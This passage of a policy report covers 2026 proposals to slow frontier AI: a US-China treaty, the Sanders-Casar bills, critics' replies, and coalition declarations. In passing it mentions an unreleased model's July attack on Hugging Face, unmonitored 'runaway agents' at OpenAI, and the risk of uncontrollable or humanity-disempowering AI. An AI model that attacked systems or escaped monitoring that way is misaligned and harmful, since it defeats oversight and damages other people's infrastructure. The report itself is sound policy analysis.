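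Modest projects would need permission too. A university in Nairobi that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations, perhaps for East African languages, would need the approval of American and Chinese inspectors. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half capacity, could do the training in about ten weeks. The inspectors might well approve, but a critic who remembers colonial licensing would notice that no African official has to approve. Regional inspectors could do the same work if Washington and Beijing were willing to trust them.

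Scher and colleagues want decision-making to reflect "underlying geopolitical realities" and want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. They expect to add countries that have significant power or particular leverage over AI development. A country with neither could join the treaty without getting a vote on the council.

#### What the nuclear record shows

The results of the nuclear treaty are mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal and joined the treaty in 1991. Countries without weapons benefited from this limited spread, since they too would suffer in a nuclear war. The world's stock of warheads has also fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000. But most of that reduction came from agreements between Washington and Moscow,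 the last of which, New START, expired in February 2026. All five original nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after the treaty's promise to disarm.

Poorer countries objected to nuclear limits that bound only weak states, but they did not defend a right to build the bomb. They wanted limits that bound powerful states too. Latin American governments agreed to keep their region free of nuclear weapons in 1967, a year before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and African governments signed a similar agreement in 1996. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that would ban nuclear weapons for everyone. Taking the same position on AI would make these countries allies of the people who want frontier labs to stop.

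None of the countries with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty banning them, so the majority that wrote it cannot enforce it against those countries. An AI treaty in which every country had an equal vote might have the same problem. A treaty between only two countries may work better, but those two would have trouble claiming to speak for the rest.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei's pacing plan starts with labs in democratic countries and leaves authoritarian governments for later. In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by blocking its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported its aims. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the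 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology.

One safety argument for keeping a lead over China is that a larger lead gives American labs more time for safety research without any need to trust Beijing. Scher and colleagues estimate the American lead at six months. If chip controls stretched it to eighteen, American labs could stop for a year and still be six months ahead when they resumed.

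Critics on the left reply that building a lead over China and then pausing for safety is still an arms race. China can't know that the lead is meant for safety, and has good reason to expect the United States to use it for power, since the plan included military superiority. So China speeds up, and the United States takes that as proof that it needs a longer lead. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures look like a threat to the other. The critics add that a government can be repressive at home without being a danger abroad, so authoritarian rule alone doesn't show that others should race a country. This point is weaker for AI than for most technologies, because a repressive government might also use a powerful model on its neighbors.

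Events since November support part of their case. A News reports that the latest American controls have slowed some Chinese models, so the American lead may have grown. But Alibaba is training the next version of its Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. This matters for any future treaty because the 2025 draft relies on tracking chips through the few companies that now make them. If China builds a separate supply chain, outside inspectors will find it harder to know how many chips it has.

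The controls may also harm safety work directly. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that several people at a Chinese AI conference said a shortage of computing power leaves labs with less for testing models. These people have an obvious interest in getting the controls lifted, and Chinese labs also seem to treat safety mainly as regulatory compliance, so more chips would not necessarily mean more testing.

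China presents itself as the defender of excluded countries. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that every country has a right to use technology peacefully, and he objected to technological barriers and overly broad ideas of national security, according to El Balad's *الصين*. He wants the UN to be the main channel for governing technology. An initiative described in China Daily similarly calls for an AI body under the UN and for help with research in developing countries. But Beijing has also proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained on sensitive data and are capable of hacking, and it negotiates about AI incidents only with Washington. A Kenyan or Bolivian diplomat might fairly conclude that both powers prefer to settle their own AI disputes outside the UN.

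### What poorer countries asked for

Governments in the Global South have mostly asked for more AI, and the four initiatives described here include no request that frontier labs stop developing it. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, drafted by China and co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. That month the African Union also approved a continental strategy in which AI is mainly a tool for development. At a meeting in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for computing, data and training. Three months later the leaders of the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for fair access to AI and for the UN to be at the center of its governance.

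That makes it awkward for a critic in a rich country to oppose AI on behalf of the Global South. But these governments may still want rules. In December 2024, for example, Brazil's Senate passed a bill that would ban some uses of AI, set strict requirements for high-risk systems and make developers pay the owners of copyrighted works. Governments also don't always speak for their people, as the letter from the Kenyan data workers shows.

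A slowdown could still suit a country that wants more AI, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country expects a race to bring it 60 units of benefit from better models, through better health care for instance, and 40 units of harm from the danger. The race is then worth 20 to it. A treaty that only stops the race removes both the benefit and the harm, so the country would prefer the race. If the treaty also gives it chips and existing models worth 30, it would prefer the treaty.

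Scher and colleagues suggest encouraging countries to join by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions where that is not enough. Sanctions could make a country sign even if the agreement left it worse off than the race did, because refusing would be worse still. A long list of signatures therefore wouldn't prove that poorer countries had agreed freely.

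Governments in the Global South have a stronger bargaining position than their computing power suggests. Scher and colleagues warn that if the United States and China stopped without global enforcement, the next closest competitor could reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. Any country with enough electricity could also host a hidden data center. A treaty therefore needs nearly every government to cooperate, which gives each of them leverage.

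Access to computing is the obvious thing to offer these countries in return for their cooperation, but current American policy would restrict it. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told reporters that he would not allow American companies to build data centers outside the United States, KJZZ reported. If he enforced that, countries hoping to host American computing would lose the investment. They could turn to Chinese suppliers, who are themselves short of advanced chips. Southeast Asian operators had already lost Chinese customers because of the November rules, which were part of a dispute their governments did not start.

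Access would also need safeguards against the dependence Birhane describes, because a supplier that can switch off a country's AI can pressure its government. A treaty could guarantee a fixed amount of computing power that no single member could withdraw, located in the countries that use it and open to treaty inspectors. It could rotate some council seats among regions and let the countries holding them vote on access and labor standards, even if the United States and China kept their veto over the training limit. Neither the United States nor China has offered terms like these.

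## Bernie Sanders's moratorium, pause and superintelligence ban

Bernie Sanders is one of the few elected politicians who have asked Washington and Beijing for a treaty to halt advanced AI. In 2026 he also introduced Senate bills to stop the construction of AI data centers, pause the training of the most capable models and ban superintelligence. Unlike his stock proposal, which would change who owns the labs, these bills would limit what anyone may build.

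### The data-center moratorium

Sanders began with data centers, which every frontier lab needs. On 25 March he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which names him as its only Senate sponsor. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, was his partner in the House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

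The bill would halt new construction, projects already under way and upgrades to existing sites. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Congress could lift the moratorium only by passing laws that ensure three things:

1. The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
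2. Workers share the gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses and spread the wealth.
3. New data centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the climate, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and need the consent of the communities they affect.

One of those laws would also have to state that the moratorium is over. No country has found a way to prevent all job losses from a new technology, so the moratorium might never end if Congress took the conditions literally. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium with an ordinary law, even if it had not met the conditions. The conditions are an opening bid, much like the leverage that Aaron Regunberg wants from a halt.

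Labs could keep training models in their existing data centers, so the bill would slow them but not stop them. Suppose that each year better methods triple what a lab can do with a given amount of computing power, in line with the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, and construction triples the amount it has. After one year, the lab could train as if it had nine times as much computing power. With construction halted, that would take two years.

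The safety condition covers only the release of products, so it would not have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face.

The bill would also ban exports of chips and servers for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has such laws, and Congress would not yet have agreed on its own when the ban began. The governments in Africa and Asia that have asked for more computing would therefore lose access to American hardware until they passed such laws.

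In April, *The Nation Is Siding With Humanity* (vanden Heuvel and Nichols, 2026) put the left-wing magazine behind Sanders. Their concerns were lost jobs, climate damage and billionaires making decisions that belong to citizens. They cited a letter on data centers from more than 230 environmental groups and a Wisconsin poll in which 69 percent said AI was developing too fast. None of these grounds depends on superintelligence, so a reader who thinks extinction talk is hype can still support the moratorium. They also quoted Zephyr Teachout, a scholar of monopoly power, who warns against a federal law that stops states from regulating AI. Sanders's bill avoids that problem for data centers by letting communities refuse them.

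As of the end of May, congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) showed no action on the moratorium bill after the day Sanders introduced it. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Moratoria in states and towns

Opponents of data centers have done better locally, though Maine shows the limits. Its legislature passed a moratorium, and the governor vetoed it.

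In November 2026, dozens of communities voted on measures to restrict data centers. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that 46 of 47 passed, and Sanders uses the same figure. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that about 33 of roughly 45 restrictive measures passed.

Sanders called the result "an unmistakable message" to Congress. Landes reports that the voters were mainly worried about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the vote is weak evidence of whether they want a pause in AI research. A Politico poll that Giella cites is better evidence for Sanders. It found that about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, though people can see that risk without wanting a ban.

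A lab that one town or state turns away can build in another, as a lab that Maine turned away could have done in New Hampshire. A national moratorium would prevent this within the United States, and Sanders's export ban is meant to stop labs from building abroad instead.

### The letter of 10 August

On 10 August Sanders wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Stanciuc (2026), in *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*, reports that he based his appeal on the companies' own promises to stop or slow down if their systems became too risky to control. He wrote, "In the interest of humanity, stand by your words. Pause AI development." He warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not.

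The demand was cleverly framed, because the executives could not call it unreasonable without disowning their promises. But Anthropic had already dropped its pledge, which Sanders's office was still quoting in September. Anthropic's reversal helps his larger argument, since a pledge that a company can withdraw is a poor substitute for a law.

The letter also asked each lab to slow alone, which the lab employees' July letter had said none could risk. Even if all three had complied, Google and xAI could have carried on. Sanders knew about the problem, because his March bill quotes two lab leaders on it. Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on a similar condition.

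The letter probably did not change what the labs did. OpenAI had slowed the release of its Astra model the week before, and the July attack is a more likely cause of the other pauses that month. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office on 3 September, said that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to keep their word. This was unfair to OpenAI, which had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. But OpenAI began to roll out Astra on the day of the press release.

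### The ban on superintelligence

The same press release announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, so Sanders had acted on his threat within a month. He and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the bill on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on the most advanced models below that level. It would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientists to advise it. The two bills differ in most respects:

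| | Data-center moratorium (March) | Superintelligence ban (September) |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Superintelligence, and for a time other advanced models |
| What ends the halt | New laws on safety, jobs and data centers | For the pause, rules and a review process at the new department. For the ban, nothing |
| Other countries | Export ban on AI hardware | Treaties, work with allies and export controls |
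| Penalties | None, apart from refusing later permits | Up to 20 years in prison, and closure of the company |

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A strict regulator might have applied those words to models already on sale. The introduced bill covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to the press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

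The narrower wording still leaves much undecided. Suppose regulators test a model in 100 fields, and it beats the average person in 80 of them and the best expert in 20. It would be superintelligent if compared with the average person but not if compared with the experts. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* makes the related point that regulators would have to decide when a model's gains across many abilities become unacceptable. Regulators would also learn what a model could do only after its developer had built it. The bill allows for this by having the department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

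The pause is easier to enforce because it depends on how much computing a lab uses. Landes puts the trigger at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and Illinois laws and ten times the limit in the 2025 treaty draft.

After the pause, companies would need government authorization to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it. This is close to the license that Altman proposed in 2023, but it would follow a pause and come with a ban on superintelligence. The old worry about regulatory capture is stronger here, because a lab with influence over the department could use it to keep competitors from developing advanced models at all.

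The penalties are far harsher than those in any state law on frontier AI. Decision makers who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit the assets involved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". In the two-lab table, a lab gains 200 by racing while the other slows. If it is worth 5,000 and would lose everything if caught, it has reason to slow once the chance of discovery exceeds 4 percent, whereas a fine of 300 would deter it only if that chance were above two in three. But a government might hesitate to close a company with millions of shareholders, and a lab could gamble on that.

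On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, two other members of Congress proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents. Common Dreams contrasted the act with Sanders and Casar's plan.

Some of the ban's support came from lab employees. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future". Neither gains commercially from limits on their employer, so their support is more credible than a rival company's would be.

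### Distrust of the owners

Safety advocates usually argue that even well-meaning executives can't slow down alone. Sanders adds that the public has no reason to think these executives mean well. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quotes his 2 December Senate speech, in which he said that critics who call him an alarmist are asking people to trust "the decency, the honesty, of the multibillionaires who own the major AI companies". He said a restaurant that made its customers sick would lose its license, while Congress lets companies sell a product that might wipe out humanity.

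Both arguments support a binding limit, which lets executives slow down if they are honest but trapped in a race and forces them to if they are greedy. Sanders therefore doesn't need to prove bad faith. This is an advantage over the strong form of the profit objection, which the labs' pauses in 2026 had weakened.

But his case also relies on the people he distrusts. The findings in his March bill quote Musk, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis on the dangers of AI or the need to control it. A reader might ask why their warnings count if their promises are worthless. One answer is that a warning, unlike a vague promise, can cost a company money by inviting regulation. The Stochastic Parrots critics would reply that warnings about powerful machines are also advertising. Sanders's case is stronger when he cites Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and Yoshua Bengio,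 because neither runs one of the companies.

His proposals also conflict. The stock fund would pay Americans from the AI companies' earnings, but a permanent ban on superintelligence, the most valuable thing the labs hope to build, would reduce those earnings. If Congress passed both, the public would own half of companies worth much less than they are today.

### Easing off and braking

Amodei called for pacing the frontier nine days after Sanders announced the ban. Sanders said Amodei's call was a start, but not enough. NDTV (2026) reported his post about racing towards a cliff, in which he wrote, "You don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes."

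A small example shows what divides them. Suppose the best models score 100 on some measure of capability, gain 20 points a year and become uncontrollable at 140. At full speed the labs reach that point in two years, and at half speed in four. Pacing is enough if researchers need three years to learn how to control such models, but if they need five, only a halt works. Nobody knows when models would become uncontrollable or how long the research would take, which is a reason to prefer a halt if a mistake would be fatal. But a halt also delays better medicines and other benefits for longer, and is harder to sustain.

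The labs have since moved a little towards him. On 30 November Amodei said Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. The same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reports both statements. Common Dreams described Anthropic's step as "halting" development, which overstates a six-week delay. OpenAI would raise its limits as safety methods improve, whereas Sanders would allow no superintelligence unless Congress changed the law. Not every company was slowing down. On 1 December Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, unveiled Ergo, a large model that anyone can download.

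Sanders also wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to use their September summit to negotiate a treaty that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. They instead agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and in November they spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so he may not have meant the systems the bill would ban.

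Sanders compares the task to the nuclear agreements between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors check. That precedent shows bitter rivals can accept intrusive inspections, but both leaders wanted the agreement, and Trump does not want this one. The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban, but a law cannot make a president negotiate willingly.

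### Whether a second-best pause is worse than none

The most developed argument against Sanders's approach is Anton Leicht's *Press Play To Continue*, written a week after Sanders introduced the moratorium and addressed to people who share his fears. Leicht thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Labs use new chips almost as soon as they exist, so there is no buildup of unused chips that could cause a sudden jump. Several private companies compete, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He argues that a halt would put all of this at risk.

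Leicht expects that any pause Congress passed would be a bad one. It would need the votes of people worried about jobs, power bills and the wealth of tech billionaires, and each of those groups is larger than the one worried about extinction. When they bargained over details, the first clauses dropped would be those that matter for extreme risk, such as the export ban and limits on work inside the labs. Politicians facing an election would then claim success and put off the treaty. Chips, money and researchers would move to countries where American voters have no say.

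Whether American labs would keep their lead under the moratorium depends largely on the export ban. If they are six months ahead, as Scher and colleagues estimate, and the moratorium halves their speed, Chinese labs at full speed would catch up in a year. If the export ban also halves Chinese speed, the gap doesn't close. So Leicht is right that a moratorium without export controls could be worse than none for someone who wants American labs to stay ahead. Sanders included export controls, but Leicht answers that supply chains move over time and that chips already abroad would stay there. Alibaba has trained models on its own chips, which supports his argument.

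Pause supporters reply that Leicht treats a halt as a way to change which labs lead, when its purpose is to gain time. They see competition between several labs as the cause of the race, not a safeguard, and they doubt that it matters who is ahead if the race ends in extinction. They also find his political forecast oddly specific, because it requires safety advocates to be strong enough to get a pause passed but too weak to influence its contents. Some would welcome even a plain data-center moratorium, because it would slow the labs.

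Sanders and Casar's September bill is some evidence for the supporters' view. It includes the features that Leicht expected to disappear, including monitoring at every stage of development and, as Casar stressed, limits on AI that builds better AI. But Leicht was predicting what would remain after bargaining, which Congress has not begun.

Leicht's own plan is to start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build a market for independent auditors, then pass targeted laws to fix the problems the auditors find. Its weakness is that the last step is too vague to show who would have the power to stop a model that an auditor finds too dangerous to exist. The Illinois law has the same gap.

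### "Pause to do what?"

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, objected to the timing. When Sanders quoted his description of OpenAI's runaway agents in September, Patel replied that "pausing right now would increase the risk of AI takeover", according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). He asked, "Pause to do what?" He would support a pause to ensure that the models about to speed up AI research on their own were well monitored, and aligned well enough to align their successors. He warned that computing power would keep accumulating during a halt.

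That last warning is a serious problem for a pause without other measures. If chipmakers and builders kept tripling the labs' computing each year, the labs would have nine times as much computing at the end of a two-year pause, and the next models could be a much bigger leap than any before. The data-center moratorium would prevent most of this buildup. The pause would in turn address a weakness of the moratorium, which lets training continue, but Sanders has not combined the two bills.

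The September bill's purpose for the pause is to set up the department and write its rules. Patel wants evidence that the models themselves are safe, which is harder to produce. The department could publish rules long before anyone knew how to control a model that improves itself, and the pause would then end too early by his standard. The sponsors' permanent ban protects against that outcome only if the department recognizes a superintelligence in time.

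Patel's preferred moment is also hard to act on, because someone has to notice that the speed-up is about to begin, and by Amodei's account it has already begun.

### Prospects in the next Congress

Sanders plans to reintroduce the ban in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. After the midterms Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, repeated its three main demands. But Leicht reports that Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman dismissed the moratorium within hours as "idiocy" and "China First". Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any that passed. Democrats could still hold hearings, where Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg might have to say under oath which of their pledges they still intend to keep.

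## Declarations signed by unions and conservatives together

Sanders's ban on superintelligence would need Republican votes to pass the Senate, and some prominent conservatives have already signed declarations with the same aim. The Future of Life Institute organized two of them, the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025 and the Pro-Human AI Declaration in 2026. People on the left and the right signed both, and unions also signed the second.

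### The Statement on Superintelligence

The institute's website dates the statement to September 2025, but its public launch was on 22 October. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute wrote and circulated the text itself. In a single sentence, the signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. A short preamble, which Gizmodo quotes, lists dangers from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" to extinction.

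*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch announcement, names Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Those closest to the left are Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, the economist Daron Acemoğlu and the disarmament campaigner Beatrice Fihn. The announcement names no union or union leader.

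The signatories didn't all read the sentence the same way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In the same announcement Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said experts "want to ban it". By June 2026 the institute reported 134,015 signatures, and many signatories may have had different policies in mind.

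The Future of Life Institute published a poll with the statement and had an obvious interest in the result. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the institute's survey of 2,000 American adults, who read short explanations of the terms and answered questions about benefits and risks. About 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI for now. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which discloses that the institute funds its publisher, splits that figure into 34 percent who would allow it once it was safe and 30 percent who would never allow it. Only the 34 percent share the statement's position, while the 30 percent are closer to Sanders's permanent ban.

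Tegmark claimed that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5 percent wanted development as quickly as possible, so he counted everyone else as opposed to a race, including the roughly 31 percent who chose neither that option nor a halt.

The institute also cites a YouGov survey from March 2025, in which 74 percent of adults worried that AI would concentrate power in technology companies and 37 percent that it could end the human race. A campaign that talked only about extinction would leave out the more common worry.

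### Drafting the Pro-Human Declaration

In early January 2026 about 90 people met in secret at a New Orleans hotel. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that Tegmark had invited them and that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The participants included union representatives, church leaders, people who had recruited Sanders to run for president, and Trump supporters. They finished a text that earlier workshops had drafted, and at least 94 percent of those present approved each of its positions.

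The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate such meetings because of their size and money. The institute had taken the opposite approach in 2017, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the resulting AI principles. Leaving the companies out partly addresses the left's complaint about industry capture. But the guest list is still private, so outsiders can't tell who was missing or what the two sides gave up to reach agreement.

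The institute released the declaration on 4 March 2026, with 33 principles under five headings. Its labor signatories included the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a body linked to the largest American federation of unions. AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, helped draft the declaration, though she missed the New Orleans meeting. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate, also signed, along with Public Citizen and Progressive Democrats of America. On the right, Bannon and Beck signed again, and so did the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

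By November, 908 people and 313 organizations had signed. One of the people was Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to lead Microsoft's AI division, although the industry had not taken part in the drafting. His signature suggests that signing requires little commitment. The number of organizations means less than it seems to, because an April copy of the list included a river club, a travel site and several names entered twice.

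### What the second text added

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the demand of the 2025 statement almost word for word. The rest deals with objections the left had been making since the 2023 pause letter.

The signatories oppose AI monopolies, government bailouts for AI companies and exemptions from regulatory oversight. They want the public to share in the wealth from AI, and they want decisions about how AI changes work to have democratic support. They would hold developers and deployers liable for defects and poor safety controls, with time limits on claims that allow for harms that appear slowly. Executives responsible for catastrophic harm, or for prohibited products aimed at children, would face criminal penalties. These penalties address a weakness of ordinary liability, which is that a company can't pay more than it is worth.

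The declaration requires an independent body to review highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them. The body would have authority to prohibit them, and the declaration explicitly rules out "industry self-regulation". This review would begin much earlier than the pre-release check that Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, has called for, so it could have applied to the kind of unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face in July.

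The declaration also addresses the complaint that the 2023 letter described machines as if they had minds. Its signatories reject legal personhood for AI and say that a system should not claim experiences it lacks. They still do not mention the badly paid workers who label training data, an issue the same critics raised in 2023.

Most of the principles are goals with no mechanism for reaching them. A supporter of breaking up the labs and a conservative who only wants to protect startups can both sign a sentence against monopoly. The text doesn't mention collective bargaining, the climate or who should own the labs. Its opposition to bailouts might rule out the plan that Dustin Guastella defended in Jacobin, in which the public would take ownership of the companies it rescued.

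The institute again supplied its own polling, which it conducted with the firm Tavern Research while running an advertising campaign worth up to $8 million. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) gives these results from 1,004 likely voters:

| Position | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Human control, strong oversight and company liability, over fast and lightly regulated AI | 80% | 10% |
| Prevent AI monopolies and share the benefits | 69% | 16% |
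| Make AI companies responsible for harms | 72% | 15% |
| Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | 69% | 9% |

73 percent of Trump voters and 89 percent of Kamala Harris voters chose the first position. The gaps are much wider than the 4.7-point margin of error, but the wording of the questions limits what they show. The first question bundled human control with protection for children, privacy and limits on corporate power, so someone who wanted safe chatbots for children but light rules for research had no option to choose. The superintelligence question asked respondents to rate a single sentence that mentioned no downsides, such as slower medical progress. The poll is good evidence that few voters like the industry's current approach, and weaker evidence that voters would support a particular law.

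### The People's AI Action Plan

Much of the left had already formed its own coalition. On 22 July 2025, a day before the Trump administration's deadline for its AI plan, more than 90 groups launched the People's AI Action Plan. The AI Now Institute published the launch statement, which accuses the industry of writing the government's policy. AI Now's directors objected to AI "that's used on us, not by us", and the president of National Nurses United complained that employers use it to cut labor costs at patients' expense.

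The coalition included AFT, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the Writers Guild of America East, Data & Society, Open Markets and DAIR, Timnit Gebru's research institute. Its members wanted teachers, workers, healthcare providers, parents and the most affected communities to decide where AI belongs, including whether some AI technologies should be used at all. They were demanding a veto over products and workplaces. The launch statement does not mention superintelligence.

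| | Statement on Superintelligence | Pro-Human Declaration | People's AI Action Plan, launch statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Prohibited until both conditions hold | Same | Not mentioned |
| Monopoly | Not mentioned | Opposed | Opposed |
| Company liability | Not mentioned | Civil, and criminal for some executives | General call for accountability |
| Workers | Economic obsolescence listed as a danger | Democratic support for changes to work | Workers help decide whether to use AI |
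| Climate and energy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Clean, affordable energy |

Ten of the plan's members had also signed the Pro-Human Declaration by April 2026, including AFT, Public Citizen and TechEquity, but AI Now, DAIR and SEIU had not. None of the three seems to have explained why, and SEIU had supported California's SB 1047, so not signing doesn't prove that a group opposes safety rules.

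The safety movement has also signed a text that labor wrote. In spring 2026 the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and three other groups led a letter urging Congress to put workers first in AI legislation and to let states pass stronger rules. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) shows that the Future of Life Institute had signed by 7 May. The letter covers workplace surveillance, discrimination and job losses, but includes no call for a halt, the institute's main demand. That the institute signed anyway is some evidence that it wants more from unions than their signatures.

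### What a union's signature shows

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed the declaration, but the AFL-CIO, a separate entity, did not. Nguyen's article first listed the AFL-CIO as a signatory, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, and later corrected this. In an attached statement, the Tech Institute supported "the spirit" of the principles, but added that nobody should treat the adoption of AI as inevitable and that workers must help shape when and how companies use it. The first of the institute's eight policies is stronger collective bargaining, which the declaration omits.

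The AFL-CIO set its policy at a convention in June 2026. North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* lists bargaining over new technology, opposing workplace surveillance, protecting creative workers and challenging technology monopolies. It mentions neither superintelligence nor a pause. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, had called the AI race "reckless and dangerous" in April, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). But when Eleanor Mueller of Semafor asked her in June whether she would support a data-center moratorium, she answered "No". The building trades see data centers as a source of good jobs, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Shuler was also skeptical of government stakes in AI companies, so she shares Sanders' dislike of the race but does not support two of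 his main proposals.

AFT is the stronger case, because the union signed as an organization and its president worked on the text. Four months later its convention adopted a long resolution, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. It supports a "tech tax", limits on the energy and water that data centers use, and a ban on companion chatbots for children under 16. It opposes direct use of AI by elementary school pupils. Delegates did not ask for a ban on superintelligence or a halt to training. They promoted the union's National Academy for AI Instruction, which AFT founded in 2025 with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. That funding gives the union something to lose by fighting the labs, although teachers can learn to use today's tools and still oppose superintelligence.

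SAG-AFTRA also signed as an organization, and its general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, signed as an individual. Several actors listed their union membership beside their names, but their signatures don't commit other members. In June, the union's own message was about copied voices, replicated images and harvested data (*SAG-AFTRA ‘On The Threat Of AI In The Workplace’*, 2026).

A signature shows that a union's leaders are willing to publicly support a ban on superintelligence, and campaigners can remind them of it later. It doesn't show that the members voted for the ban or that the union will commit money and political favors to it. The union letters for SB 1047 were better evidence of policy because they backed a specific bill that a governor had to sign or veto.

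### The case for an alliance

In August 2026 a newsletter post asked left organizers to do more than sign declarations. The post presents the Hugging Face attack as ordinary corporate negligence, without relying on the risk of extinction. It argues that OpenAI had cheap ways to monitor its agents and didn't use them, that no company will face legal consequences, and that the industry can now sell protection against a danger it created.

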